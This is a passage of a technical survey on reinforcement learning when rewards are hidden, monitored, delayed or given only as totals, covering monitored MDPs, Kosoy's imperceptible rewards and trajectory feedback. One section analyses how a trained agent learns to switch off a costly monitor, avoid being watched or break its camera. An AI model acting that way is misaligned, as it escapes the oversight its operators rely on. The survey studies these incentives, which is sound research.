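With natural logarithms and a threshold of 1, log t is 6.9 at step 1,000, so the agent explores if it has tried some pair six times or fewer. At step 1,000,000, log t is 13.8, so the agent explores only if it has tried some pair fewer than 14 times. In the corridor, collecting the left coin with the button pressed has its own count, which starts at zero. That pair eventually becomes the goal, whatever the agent's estimates of the coins.

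The agent keeps an extra table for every state-action pair that might become a goal, so that it can reach its goals quickly. Each entry estimates how often the agent will visit the goal after taking a given action in a given state, with later visits counting for less. The agent learns these tables, called successor functions, by Q-learning with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. It can compute this reward itself, so the monitor can't hide it. The agent also makes occasional random moves to avoid getting stuck while the tables are still inaccurate.

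Parisi and colleagues prove that the share of time spent exploring shrinks to zero. If there are K pairs and the agent needs at most D steps on average to reach any of them, the expected share after t steps is below

(K × D / t) × (log t / threshold + 1)

For 48 pairs, 10 steps and a threshold of 1, this bound is 49% after 10,000 steps and 0.7% after a million.

They tested the method on small grid worlds with a large coin worth 1 and distracting coins worth 0.1. One world has quicksand that traps the agent and toxic clouds worth −10. In another, River Swim, a current pushes the agent away from the large reward. They combined the worlds with five monitors:

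| Monitor | How the agent gets to see a reward |
|---|---|
| Random | Each nonzero reward shows half the time |
| Ask | The agent asks, for −0.2 |
| Button | A button turns monitoring on, for −0.2 per step until the agent presses it again |
| Many experts | The agent asks one of several experts, for −0.2, but only one of them is available at a time |
| Level up | The agent completes a sequence of actions at −0.2 each, and a mistake sends it back to the start |

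Each of the six exploration methods ran 100 times per combination. All of them used a learned reward table to fill in rewards the agent couldn't see, so they differed mainly in how they explored. Only Directed Exploration-Exploitation found the best policy in the vast majority of runs for every combination. Optimism did very well when every reward was visible and every move had a predictable result. But it failed even with the random monitor, where the agent would have seen every reward if it had tried each action a few more times. The reward table started with random values, and these errors led the agent to avoid the places where it could have corrected them.

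The method spreads its effort evenly across pairs, which is wasteful when most of them are irrelevant to the best policy. It also needs a count for every pair, so it works only when there are few enough pairs to list.

### Rewards that never show

If the monitor hides a reward under every setting, the agent cannot observe it, however it explores. Kazemipour and colleagues call a monitored MDP with such a reward unsolvable. One example is the earlier choice between taking the gold and going left to an unseen snake or treasure.

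An agent that can never observe some rewards can still aim for the minimax-optimal policy. Of all the worlds that agree with everything the agent could ever observe, this policy is the best one for the world where every permanently hidden reward is r_min, the lowest possible reward. If no reward is permanently hidden, there is only one such world, and the minimax-optimal policy is the best policy for it.

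Suppose the snake is worth −10, the gold 1 and the treasure 5. Going left could lead to the snake, so the minimax-optimal policy takes the gold for a guaranteed reward of 1. If the treasure is actually on the left, the agent earns 4 less than it could have on every trip.

The rule also doesn't depend on how likely the treasure is. If the chance of treasure were reasonably estimated at 90%, going left would be worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 3.5 on average, but the cautious agent would still take the gold. Going left is worth more on average than taking the gold when the chance of treasure is above about 73%.

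The agent may also avoid harmless actions. If a robot can never observe the reward for crossing the back hallway, it has to assume that each crossing earns the lowest possible reward. It may take a long detour or leave the laundry undone to avoid a hallway that nobody minds it using. How much it will give up to avoid the hallway depends on r_min, the lower limit on rewards, which someone has to supply. If that limit is far too low, the agent will be more cautious than it needs to be.

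### Monitored MBIE-EB

Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm, Monitored MBIE-EB, learns the minimax-optimal policy without knowing in advance which rewards are permanently hidden. It extends model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus (MBIE-EB), an older method that keeps a model of the average reward for each action and the frequency of each result. MBIE-EB adds a bonus of β/√N to the reward for an action tried N times. With β at 1, the bonus is 1 after one try and 0.1 after a hundred. The method then calculates the best plan for the model with these bonuses and follows it.

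In a monitored MDP, the agent can be sure of one part of the world and unsure of another, so the new algorithm gives each unknown its own bonus:

R̃(s, a) = R̄ᵉ + R̄ᵐ + βᵉ/√Nᵉ + βᵐ/√Nᵐ + β/√N

R̄ᵉ and R̄ᵐ are the average environment and monitor rewards. Nᵉ counts how often the agent has seen the reward for this environment state and action, excluding tries that produced a blank. Nᵐ counts how often it has tried this monitor action in this monitor state. N counts how often it has tried the full combination of states and actions, and the bonus based on N covers uncertainty about what happens next. With 12 environment state-action pairs and 4 monitor state-action pairs, there are 48 combinations but only 16 average rewards to learn.

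This formula alone would fail in an unsolvable problem. If a reward is never shown, Nᵉ stays at zero, the bonus never shrinks, and the agent keeps going back to try to observe the reward. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore replace the environment reward and its bonus with r_min whenever Nᵉ is zero. This creates the opposite problem, because the agent now values every reward it hasn't yet seen at r_min and has no reason to try to observe it.

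The solution is a second learner with a different objective. In "observe" episodes, the agent ignores the task and tries to see rewards it has never seen. For each combination that might reveal one, the second learner calculates an upper bound on the chance that the reward will show next time. After N tries that all produced a blank, the bound is

1 − e^(−b/N)

where b sets how confident the bound should be. With b at 3, it is 95% after one blank, 26% after ten and 3% after a hundred. A smaller general bonus encourages the agent to try unfamiliar combinations. In the corridor, each blank at the left coin lowers the bound for collecting it with the button off, until pressing the button first becomes the more promising plan. Once the agent has seen a coin's reward, the second learner stops looking for it.

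The remaining episodes are "optimize" episodes, in which the agent uses the pessimistic model. The number of observe episodes grows only as the logarithm of the total number of episodes, reaching about seven in the first thousand if the logarithm is natural. An agent in an unsolvable problem therefore wastes a shrinking share of its time looking for rewards it can't observe.

Kazemipour and colleagues prove the first bound on how long learning takes in a monitored MDP. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's policy is within ε of the minimax-optimal value at all but

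Õ( |S| |A| H / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁵ ρ) )

time steps. |S| and |A| are the numbers of joint states and actions, H is the maximum length of an episode, and Õ hides constants and logarithms, including the dependence on δ. The new quantity is ρ, the smallest nonzero chance that a reward shows. A monitor that works 5% of the time makes the bound 20 times as large as one that always works. Kazemipour and colleagues show in a simpler problem without states that this dependence on ρ is essentially unavoidable. The other factors grow quickly too. Halving ε multiplies the bound by 8, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 100,000.

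The theorem is a poor guide to running the algorithm because it puts all the observe episodes at the start and its constants are impractical. In their experiments, Kazemipour and colleagues used the logarithmic schedule instead, tuning both it and the bonuses by hand for each environment.

The main test of Monitored MBIE-EB is Bottleneck, a grid with gold worth 0.1, a treasure chest worth 1, a snake worth −10 and several cells whose reward is also −10 but is never shown. The agent can press a button to turn on monitoring, and it then receives −0.2 per step. Monitored MBIE-EB learned to avoid the cells with hidden rewards, reach the chest and switch off the monitor, even when monitoring revealed a reward only 5% of the time. It needed about 30% fewer steps when given a correct description of that unreliable monitor in advance. Directed Exploration-Exploitation kept walking into the cells with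 hidden rewards. Monitored MBIE-EB did better than Directed Exploration-Exploitation on 43 of 48 benchmarks from Parisi and colleagues' work, and about as well on the other five.

The Bottleneck result partly reflects starting values. Directed Exploration-Exploitation began with random guesses about rewards, and nothing corrected its guesses for the hidden cells. Kazemipour and colleagues acknowledge that it would also reach the minimax-optimal policy eventually if it started with pessimistic guesses. Bottleneck also favours caution, because its hidden cells really are as bad as possible. If one of them had contained a second treasure, the minimax-optimal policy would have missed it.

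### Guessing hidden rewards from similar situations

The algorithms above store a separate table entry for each state, so they can't apply what they learn about one state to similar ones. After learning that houseplants in the living room need water, they would treat a similar plant in the bedroom as a complete unknown. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, replaced the tables with neural networks, which give similar predictions for similar inputs.

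A robot moves around a 10 × 10 grid with eight plants. It receives 1 for watering a dry or partly dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one and −0.2 for watering the floor. A table for this task would need to cover more than 10¹⁸ states, so the robot uses two networks. One learns to predict the environment reward from the cases where the robot sees it, and the other learns Q-values from those predictions. When the robot had to ask for monitoring and received −0.2 each time it asked, it soon learned to water properly and stopped asking. Robots that treated unseen rewards as zero or ignored them did worse and never stopped asking.

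In the next test, monitoring was free but covered only the left half of the room. The robot learned to water plants about equally well in both halves, although it never saw a reward on the right. This problem is formally unsolvable, because watering on the right might be harmful and the robot would never see evidence of that. The network succeeded because it correctly predicted that plants on the right were like plants on the left.

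Mohammedalamen and Bowling then put four cacti in the unmonitored half, with a reward of −1 for watering one. The robot could tell cacti from ordinary plants because each plant had a three-digit code, 110 for an ordinary plant and 011 for a cactus. It still watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants. Mohammedalamen and Bowling call this overgeneralisation.

The remedy is to train 500 reward networks from different random starting points. Their predictions tend to be similar in familiar situations and to differ in unfamiliar ones. To improve the policy, the method draws N of the networks and averages the k that give the policy the lowest scores. Using the lowest 1 of 10 is very cautious, the lowest 5 of 10 is less so, and all 10 is not cautious at all.

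For this test the monitored half contained both plants and cacti, and the unmonitored half also had four plants of new types. The last two columns show watering as a multiple of the figure for the ordinary network:

| Plant | Waterings per episode, one network | Worst 5 of 10 | Worst 1 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, monitored half | 3.28 | ×1.30 | ×1.29 |
| Ordinary, unmonitored half | 4.13 | ×1.17 | ×1.16 |
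| New type 100 | 4.01 | ×0.20 | ×0.19 |
| New type 111 | 0.10 | ×0.56 | ×0.41 |
| New type 010 | 0.01 | ×0.27 | ×0.25 |

No policy watered the other two new types, 001 and 101. The ordinary network watered type 100 more than it watered familiar plants in the monitored half, although the figure for type 100 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.81 to 8.02. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest this is because 100 is the exact opposite of the code for a cactus, so the plant looked as unlike a cactus as possible.

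The cautious policies watered type 100 about a fifth as much and still took care of the ordinary plants. But the table measures only caution, and some of the new plants might have needed water. The robot had also already seen penalties for watering cacti, which let the networks' predictions differ. If it had only ever seen plants that benefit from water, all 500 networks might have predicted that every plant does.

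### Whether the agent treats silence as approval or avoids being watched

Parisi and colleagues argue that a household robot should neither take silence as approval nor try to avoid monitoring. Their reward table partly achieves this by giving a spill the same reward whether or not the owner is home. A pessimistic agent goes further by treating any reward it has never seen as the worst possible. But both parts of the claim depend on assumptions that can fail in an ordinary house.

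One assumption is that the owner's presence doesn't affect the true reward. This holds for spills but not for vacuuming, which annoys the owner when she is on the phone but bothers nobody when she is out. If the designer treats her presence only as part of the monitor, the robot sees rewards for vacuuming only when she is home, learns that vacuuming is bad, and leaves the carpet dirty. If the designer makes her presence part of the environment, vacuuming an empty house becomes a separate action whose reward the robot may never see. The designer has to choose the right division between monitor and environment, because the robot can't learn it from the rewards it sees.

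The owner's silence also has to be unrelated to how well the robot did. Suppose a quick way of stacking plates gives a reward of 1 half the time and −10 the other half, when a plate breaks, and the owner praises good results but says nothing about bad ones. She is truthful in the technical sense, and the robot keeps seeing rewards for stacking, so the three conditions for convergence can all hold. But the rewards it sees average 1, while the true average is −4.5, so a robot that ignores silence will go on breaking plates. The proof assumes that the visible rewards have the same average as all rewards, which is false if bad results are less likely to be shown.

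An agent with an accurate reward table gains nothing by hiding a spill. But it also maximises the monitor reward, so whenever monitoring carries a penalty of 0.2 in these benchmarks, a well-trained agent stops asking for the reward or switches the monitor off. An owner who wants the camera left on has to make the monitor reward positive, because at zero the robot's total reward is the same with the camera on or off. Switching the camera off is also safe only while the true rewards stay the same, as the theory assumes. If the owner buys a rug that mustn't get wet, a robot with its camera off won't observe the penalty for wetting it.

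A broken sensor is a more serious problem. The convergence proof requires every state to be reachable from every other, which fails if the robot can permanently break its camera. An agent that seeks out whatever it has tried least will eventually try breaking the camera, possibly before it has learned what the camera could have shown it.

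## Rewards that can be measured only by experiment

Many goals have rewards that the agent never sees directly but can estimate by an experiment. Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, calls such rewards imperceptible and gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to a malaria charity to save someone in Africa. Alice usually can't see the result when it happens, if she ever does. She could check by reading the charity's records or visiting the village, but that takes time and money. Active reinforcement learning, where the agent can see its reward instantly for a fixed penalty, is a special case. In a monitored MDP, by contrast, the agent sees its reward as either a number or a blank, and switching the monitor on does not disturb the task.

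### A reward that no experiment can reach

The obvious model is a POMDP in which the reward depends on the hidden state. Kosoy's first example shows that this model allows rewards that no agent could learn to maximise. The agent starts in a state with a reward of 1/2 and then chooses between two switches at every step. One always leads to a good state with a reward of 1, and the other always leads to a bad state with a reward of 0. The agent knows all this except which switch is which.

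The agent receives the same observation whatever it does, so it can never find out which switch is the good one, even though no mistake is permanent and it knows what every state is worth. Kosoy compares this to Alice caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster in a world that behaves the same whether or not the monster exists.

Kazemipour and colleagues assume the worst about rewards the agent never observes. Kosoy instead lets the reward function depend only on things the agent could in principle detect.

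### Why averaging hides the regret

One apparent solution is to replace the hidden reward with its expected value given everything the agent has seen, which the agent can calculate. This doesn't change any policy's expected return, because averaging the rewards before adding them up gives the same expected total.

The regret changes, however. Kosoy uses Bayesian regret, which is regret averaged over the learner's prior beliefs. Suppose the two arrangements of the switches are equally likely and γ is 0.9. The starting state contributes 0.5 to the return, and the later steps contribute up to 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. Whatever the learner does, it is in the good state half the time on average, so its expected return is 0.5 + 4.5 = 5. An informed agent, which knows from the start which switch is good, earns 9.5.

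After the replacement, the reward is 1/2 at every step, because the observations never reveal anything. The informed agent now earns 5 as well:

| Reward used | Learner's return | Informed agent's return | Regret | Regret at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 / (2(1 − γ)) | 1/2 + γ / (1 − γ) | γ / (2(1 − γ)) | 4.5 |
| Expected reward | 1 / (2(1 − γ)) | 1 / (2(1 − γ)) | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the informed agent knows which switch is good but has to score itself as if it didn't. The learner's regret is 0 even though it does no better than a coin flip, whereas a regret of 0 would normally mean that it has nothing left to learn. The replacement also makes the reward depend on the whole history of observations, which can make the calculations much harder for a general-purpose algorithm.

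### States defined by what the agent could observe

Kosoy solves this by attaching rewards to predictions instead of hidden labels. An instrumental state is a complete set of predictions about what the agent would observe under every possible course of action. She defines it one step at a time. With no steps left, there is nothing to predict, so there is only one instrumental state. With n + 1 steps left, an instrumental state gives, for each action, the probability of each observation and the n-step instrumental state that would follow it. Continuing this forever gives the full definition.

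Two situations count as the same instrumental state if every policy would produce the same observations with the same probabilities from either one. In the example with the switches, the starting state, the good state and the bad state are all one instrumental state. A reward function on instrumental states must give all three the same value, which rules the example out.

A less extreme case is a device with two buttons that works only once. Pressing either button turns a lamp green or red. The instrumental state consists of the probability p of green after pressing the first button and the probability q of green after pressing the second. The possible states form a square, with p along one side and q along the other.

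Whether a reward is measurable therefore depends on the agent. Alice can travel, so the health of someone in Africa affects what she could observe. A robot that is sealed in a room and gets no news from outside can't have an instrumental reward function that depends on that person's health.

The definition also helps when an agent changes its model of the world. A reward for "the number of gears inside the device" would lose its meaning if the agent concluded that the device had no gears. A reward based on predictions has a value in any model that makes predictions.

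### Why the reward has to be affine and continuous

Kosoy defines an instrumental reward function as a continuous, affine function of the instrumental state. Affine means that for any two instrumental states μ and ν, and any weight w between 0 and 1,

R(wμ + (1 − w)ν) = w R(μ) + (1 − w) R(ν)

The reward for a mixture is the average of the rewards for its parts. To see why she requires this, suppose that one factory makes equal numbers of two versions of the two-button device, one always green and the other always red, and ships them in identical boxes. A second factory makes devices that choose the colour at random when someone presses a button. Each device works only once, so a buyer who gets one device can't tell which factory made it.

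Suppose that the reward is p². Devices from the first factory are worth 1 or 0, for an average of 1/2, and every device from the second is worth 1/4. The buyer would prefer the first factory because of a difference that no observation could reveal, which is the same problem as with the switches. An affine reward such as 0.75p + 0.25q averages 1/2 for both factories. Kosoy bases the requirement that rewards be affine on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which shows that, given a few assumptions about rational choice, an agent should value a lottery at the average value of its prizes.

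Continuity means that observations in the distant future can make only a small difference to the reward. A reward of 1 if a lamp ever turns green, and 0 otherwise, is not continuous. A lamp that turns green after a million steps looks the same until then as one that never does, but the rewards differ by 1.

### Every such reward has an experiment

In Kosoy's framework, an experiment is a policy that can also decide to stop, together with a score for each possible record of actions and observations. The scores must be bounded, and the policy must be certain to stop eventually in every environment. Her main theorem links these experiments to instrumental reward functions in both directions:

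- For any experiment, the average score is a continuous, affine function of the instrumental state at the start.
- For any continuous, affine reward function with values between 0 and 1, there is an experiment whose average score equals the reward.

For the reward 0.75p + 0.25q, the agent can press the first button with probability 75% and the second with probability 25%, then score 1 for green and 0 for red. The expected score equals the reward, so the score is an unbiased estimate. A single run is very imprecise, because it can only give 0 or 1.

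A reward can also depend on observations arbitrarily far in the future, and no experiment can check them all before it stops. The proof therefore starts with an approximation based on a limited number of steps and adds a series of corrections based on more and more steps. The experiment picks one of these terms at random and scales up the score to make up for the terms it skipped.

Suppose there is only one correction, between −0.25 and 0.25. The agent runs a short experiment to measure the approximation 80% of the time, and a long experiment to measure the correction, with scores from −1 to 1, the other 20%. It multiplies either score by 1.25. The average result is the short experiment's average score (0.8 × 1.25 = 1) plus a quarter of the long experiment's (0.2 × 1.25 = 0.25), which equals the approximation plus the correction. Because of this scaling, the scores in Kosoy's proof range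 from −2 to 2 for a reward between 0 and 1, though she notes that the range is wider than necessary.

The theorem guarantees an estimate of the reward as it was when the experiment began, but the agent may be unable to collect that reward afterwards.

### A shuttered box and two metals

Kosoy illustrates this with an imaginary agent called Clippy that wants paperclips to exist inside a closed box. Levers outside the box control machinery inside that bends scrap metal, and the sounds from the box give only a hint of the result. A few mice inside also wreck things. Clippy can open a shutter and look through a window, but the levers don't work while the shutter is open, and opening it makes the machinery thrash and ruin whatever was there.

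Clippy measures its reward by opening the shutter and counting the paperclips. No paperclips last if it does this after every pull of a lever, but if it never looks, it can't tell whether the levers are producing only bent scrap. The sensible approach is to practise with the levers, look occasionally, and otherwise keep the shutter closed. A monitored MDP can't describe this box because its monitor has no effect on the environment, whereas opening the shutter does.

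In Kosoy's other example, a robot has to sort balls into bins by weight. Each ball is solid gold or solid silver, and the robot can see every ball, every bin and its own arm. But it doesn't know which metal is heavier, so it can't tell by looking whether it has sorted the balls correctly. It can find out by running an experiment that determines a ball's weight. Once it knows which metal is heavier, it can judge any arrangement by sight.

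The robot's state is fully visible and only the reward is hidden. Its reward function on instrumental states is fixed, but the reward for "gold ball in the left-hand bin" depends on how gold balls behave, which the robot has to learn.

### What the experiments do to regret

Kosoy's regret bound covers agents like the sorting robot. There are finitely many states and actions, and the agent sees the state but doesn't know the transition probabilities. It has a prior over the possibilities and an experiment for estimating the reward of each state. She shows that as γ approaches 1, some policy keeps the Bayesian regret below about

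C × ∛[ (τ + t) (D_MB + 1) (D_RVO + 1) (1 − γ) ln(1 / (1 − γ)) ]

The cube root covers the whole product. Returns here are multiplied by 1 − γ, so that a regret of 0.1 means losing a tenth of the maximum reward per step on average. The other terms are:

- C is a constant that is the same for every problem.
- t is the longest expected duration of an experiment, over all starting states and environments.
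- τ is the most that an optimal agent can lose in total, before the multiplication by 1 − γ, by starting in the worst state instead of the best, in the limit as γ approaches 1.
- D_MB measures how quickly the number of distinguishable reward functions grows as the agent compares them more finely.
- D_RVO is roughly the length of the longest list of states on which measuring the earlier rewards still leaves each later one uncertain.

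If the sorting robot has only two possible reward functions, one for each answer about which metal is heavier, D_MB is 0 and D_RVO is 1. One accurate measurement that distinguishes the two functions determines every other reward.

The agent in the proof uses a modified form of posterior sampling. After drawing an environment, it follows the matching policy for a random number of steps, between 1 and 2T − 1. It then runs the experiment in whatever state it has reached, and draws again. Ordinary posterior sampling got stuck in the corridor with the two coins because the best policy for each environment it drew never included pressing the button. This agent runs the experiment whether or not the policy calls for it. Because the timing is random, the agent may measure at any step, so it can't keep visiting a state without ever checking the reward there.

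The cube root comes from the choice of T. Running the experiments and recovering from them adds about (τ + t)/T to the regret. A larger T reduces this, but the agent measures less often and so makes more mistakes about the reward. Ignoring the two dimensions, those mistakes add about √(T(1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ))). The two amounts are equal when T is proportional to the cube root of 1/((1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ))), and substituting that value gives the bound.

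A discount factor γ corresponds to a horizon of roughly N = 1/(1 − γ) steps. When the agent cannot perceive its reward, the bound on its average loss per step falls as N^(−1/3), ignoring logarithms, so the bound on its total loss grows as N^(2/3), the rate for hard partial-monitoring games such as the email filter that must request labels. When the agent can perceive its reward, the bound on total loss grows only as √N, the rate for easy games. Raising γ from 0.999 to 0.999999 reduces the part of the per-step bound that depends on γ from 0.19 to 0.024 for imperceptible rewards and from 0.083 to 0.0037 for perceptible ones.

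The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, although the agent has to learn what every action does in every state. The regret from this learning shrinks faster than the rest as γ approaches 1, so it drops out in the limit. Kosoy warns that it may still be significant in practice, because a realistic model can have an enormous number of states. The bound also requires the expected duration of the experiments to be limited, whereas the equivalence theorem only ensures that they stop. She proves that a suitable experiment exists if the influence of later observations on the reward shrinks geometrically. She leaves the case of hidden states to a later essay.

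### Traps, death and forgotten history

The bound is useful only if τ is finite, which rules out traps (mistakes the agent can never undo). *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) gives an example in which one action leads permanently to a reward of −1 and the other to +1, and the agent doesn't know which is which. It can find out only by choosing, and then it can't switch. An experiment can be a trap too, for instance if opening the shutter might jam the machinery for good.

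The agent's death is usually a trap, and it can also prevent the reward from depending on what happens afterwards. Kosoy describes a bodyguard robot that can save someone only by stopping bullets with its body. If a dead robot receives the same blank observation forever, all the situations after its death are one instrumental state with one reward, so the robot can't prefer dying and saving the person to dying without saving them.

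She considers several ways around this. The robot could imagine itself as a ghost that keeps observing the world but can't affect it, though she thinks this is very fragile. Or the designer could give up on learning guarantees and only ask the robot to maximise its expected return under its prior. This allows unobservable rewards, including different rewards for different situations after death. But the robot then has no guarantee of doing well in any particular environment, and the optimal policy is intractable to compute.

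A third approach is delegative reinforcement learning, in which the agent can hand decisions to an adviser who knows about the traps. The rewards after death could then be arbitrary, as long as the rewards before it are instrumental and the agent knows a safe way to estimate them. If the adviser, when asked, acts to shut the agent down, the agent would help. Kosoy considers a regret bound plausible here but did not prove one.

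Some rewards also depend on the past. Suppose a robot has to put the furniture back where it stood this morning. If the robot forgets the original layout and nobody else recorded it, no experiment on the room will show whether the robot succeeded. Kosoy calls a reward semi-instrumental if it depends on the history of observations as well as the instrumental state. The agent can estimate such a reward as long as it remembers that history. The sorting robot's reward is a mild case, because it depends on the latest observation.

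Allowing any dependence on history would make the concept too broad, because every policy is optimal for some semi-instrumental reward. For example, a robot that spins in circles is optimal if the reward is 1 when it has been spinning up to now and 0 otherwise. Kosoy therefore thinks the narrower class is a better model of goal-directed behaviour.

### Where the reward function comes from

A designer who wants paperclips pictures a world containing metal, boxes and paperclips. That picture gives rewards for some instrumental states, but not for every one the agent might encounter. Kosoy suggested extending the reward to the rest by choosing the shortest program that computes a suitable experiment and its scores. She left open whether this works. *The Pointers Problem* raises a similar difficulty for human values, which depend on unobserved variables in a person's model of the world. Four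 years after her essay, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy still listed values that depend on unobserved things among the key problems for a theory of agents.

A more radical approach defines reward without reference to the agent's observations. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel propose a theory in which an agent reasons about which computations the universe carries out. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) argues that this automatically solves the problem of unobserved rewards, because the reward depends on those computations wherever they occur. If a person's experiences are computations, the agent can value the recovery of someone in Africa without defining that recovery in terms of its own observations.

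In the original version, the hypotheses always included the possibility that every computation was taking place, and the agent planned for the worst case. An agent that wanted to prevent someone's suffering would therefore have to assume that the suffering was happening whatever it did, and would have no reason to act. The 2025 work changes the construction to remove this limitation.

Defining the reward this way still doesn't give the agent evidence about it. If two hypotheses predict the same observations under every policy but disagree about which computations take place, the agent seems to be in the same position as in the example of the two switches. It can specify the reward exactly, but no experiment will show whether it is receiving that reward.

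## Rewards that arrive late or only as a total

Even accurate rewards can be hard to learn from if they arrive late or only as a total. If the household robot's owner gives one verdict at the end of the month, the robot has to work out how much each chore contributed to it. Researchers call this problem credit assignment.

Late rewards are easier to learn from when each one identifies the action that earned it. Suppose the owner inspects each chore ten days after the robot does it and leaves a note naming the chore. The robot can match every reward to its action, so its estimates eventually become as accurate as if she had reacted at once. But it may repeat a mistake for ten days before the note arrives. In a house that doesn't change, the delay adds a roughly fixed amount to the regret, which matters less as the months pass.

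Delayed notes are more harmful when they don't name the chore. Suppose the robot alternates daily between a good mopping method, with a reward of 1, and a bad one, with a reward of 0, and each note arrives a day late. If the robot credits each note to the mopping it did on the day the note arrived, it will conclude that the bad method is the good one. If it instead keeps to one method for 20 days at a time, only the first note in each block belongs to the other method, and the average rewards are 0.95 for the good method and 0.05 for the bad one. The drawback is that each test of the bad method lasts 20 days.

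The owner might also give the robot only the total reward for a whole evening. Or she might let it explore the house before telling it what she wants done.

### Exploring before anyone sets the reward

An agent that explores without a reward function can't favour promising places. It can only learn how actions lead from state to state, and then calculate a policy once it has the rewards. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, study two versions of this problem. In reward-free exploration, the reward function can be anything. In reward-agnostic exploration, it comes from a limited list fixed in advance. With S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, an agent can get within ε of the best return after about this many episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms:

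- Reward-free: S²AH³ / ε²
- Reward-agnostic: SAH³ / ε² + S²AH⁴ / ε

Ridel and Cohen prove that no algorithm can improve on the reward-free figure if the transition probabilities can differ from step to step. The first term of the reward-agnostic figure is smaller by a factor of S. That term matches the known lower limit for finding the best policy for a single reward function, so when ε is small enough, not knowing which reward on the list will apply adds almost nothing.

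In a house with 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, the 1/ε² term in the newer bound is the larger one when ε is below 1/200. In the best earlier bound, by Li and colleagues, ε must be below about one in 500 million.

The ideal exploration policy in Ridel and Cohen's analysis maximises the sum of the logarithms of its visit probabilities over every state, action and step. Halving the chance of a rare visit lowers this sum as much as halving that of a common one, which keeps the policy from making rare visits too unlikely. The agent can't calculate this policy without knowing the transitions, so their algorithm approximates it by learning from artificial rewards that it constructs.

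### Solving for the rewards behind a total

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, study an agent that sees every state and action in an episode but only the sum of the rewards. They give the example of a self-driving car, where a person can score a whole drive much more easily than every moment of it. If n(s, a) is the number of times the agent took action a in state s during the episode, then

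expected total = Σ n(s, a) r(s, a)

The agent knows the counts and sees the total, so each episode gives it one equation for the unknown rewards r. Suppose a robot cleans two rooms and earns a fixed reward per visit to each:

| Evening | Kitchen visits | Bathroom visits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Only one pair of rewards fits both evenings, 3 for the kitchen and 1 for the bathroom.

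Now suppose the robot also passes through a hallway once on every trip to the bathroom, and never otherwise. The two counts are always equal, so the totals show only that the hallway and the bathroom are worth 1 together. The hallway could be worth 0 and the bathroom 1, or the hallway −4 and the bathroom 5, and more evenings of the same kind won't show which is right.

If every policy visits the two rooms equally often, the robot doesn't need to know their separate rewards, because only the sum affects the return. If the robot could turn back in the hallway, the hallway's own reward would matter, but the robot could learn it by turning back for a single evening. In general, a policy's expected return is its expected visit counts multiplied by the rewards, so if uncertainty about the rewards affects which policy is best, some policy can resolve it. The best policy can therefore always be identified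 when the totals are right on average, which isn't true when the snake or treasure is permanently hidden.

With noisy totals, the agent uses least squares, which picks the rewards whose predicted totals have the smallest squared errors:

r̂ = (DᵀD + λI)⁻¹ DᵀV

D has one row of visit counts per episode, V lists the totals, I is the identity matrix, and the small number λ keeps the solution from becoming extreme when there is little data.

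Some estimates can be much less accurate than others. Suppose the robot enters the hallway and the bathroom 10 times each one evening, and the next evening enters the bathroom one time fewer. It estimates the bathroom's reward by subtracting the second evening's total from the first. If each total can be off by 1, this estimate can be off by 2. But dividing the first evening's total by 10 gives an estimate of the two rooms' combined reward that is off by at most 0.1.

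### What a total does to regret

Efroni and colleagues give three algorithms built on this estimate. The table compares their regret bounds over K episodes with the best possible rate when the agent sees every reward. The last column gives the number that multiplies √K for 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms:

| Feedback and method | Regret | Multiplier of √K |
|---|---|---|
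| Every reward | H√(SAK) | 89 |
| Total, transitions known, optimism | SAH√K | 800 |
| Total, transitions known, random noise | (SA)^(3/2) H√K | 7,200 |
| Total, transitions unknown, random noise | S² A^(3/2) H^(3/2) √K | 101,000 |

The bound in every row still grows with the square root of K. The email filter learned at the slower two-thirds rate because requesting labels added to its loss, whereas here the learner sees a total after every episode without any extra loss. But the multipliers mean that learning could take far longer. Efroni and colleagues leave open how much of the gap a better algorithm could close.

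The optimistic method has the best bound of the three, but its planning problem is computationally intractable in general. The other methods add random noise to the estimated rewards, with more noise where past visits leave the estimates less certain, and then plan as if the noisy estimates were correct. If the totals from earlier evenings don't distinguish the hallway's reward from the bathroom's, the noise will sometimes make the hallway alone look attractive, and the robot will test it by going there. When the transitions are unknown, the agent also gets a bonus for actions it has rarely tried.

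A policy-gradient method can work without individual rewards because its formula requires only the return. Efroni and colleagues warn that without deliberate exploration, the number of episodes it needs can grow exponentially with episode length.

### One verdict, pass or fail

A robot that folds clothes may find out only whether it succeeded, which is less information than a total reward. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that gets only this feedback for each episode. The paper assumes that the chance of success is σ(x), where σ is the sigmoid from the Boltzmann choice rule and x is a weighted sum of known features of the trajectory, with weights that the learner has to find.

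The best action can now depend on what happened earlier, even if the state is the same. Suppose that x is the sum of a score for each step, and that the last step offers a safe action that adds 0 and a gamble that adds 3 or −3 with equal probability:

| Sum so far | Chance of success, safe | Chance of success, gamble |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 25% |
| 3 | 95% | 75% |

A robot that is doing badly should take more risks, like a football team losing near the end of a match, but a policy that looks only at the current state can't do this.

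Chatterji and colleagues' algorithm has a regret bound that grows at about √N over N episodes. The bound also grows with the square root of κ, the largest possible value of 1 / (p(1 − p)), where p is an episode's chance of success. This expression is 4 at p = 50% and 101 at p = 1%. Learning whether an episode succeeded is less informative when failure is almost certain. Planning in this algorithm may be intractable, so the researchers offer a faster version with a slightly worse bound for problems where the features add up over steps and the agent can explore all of them.

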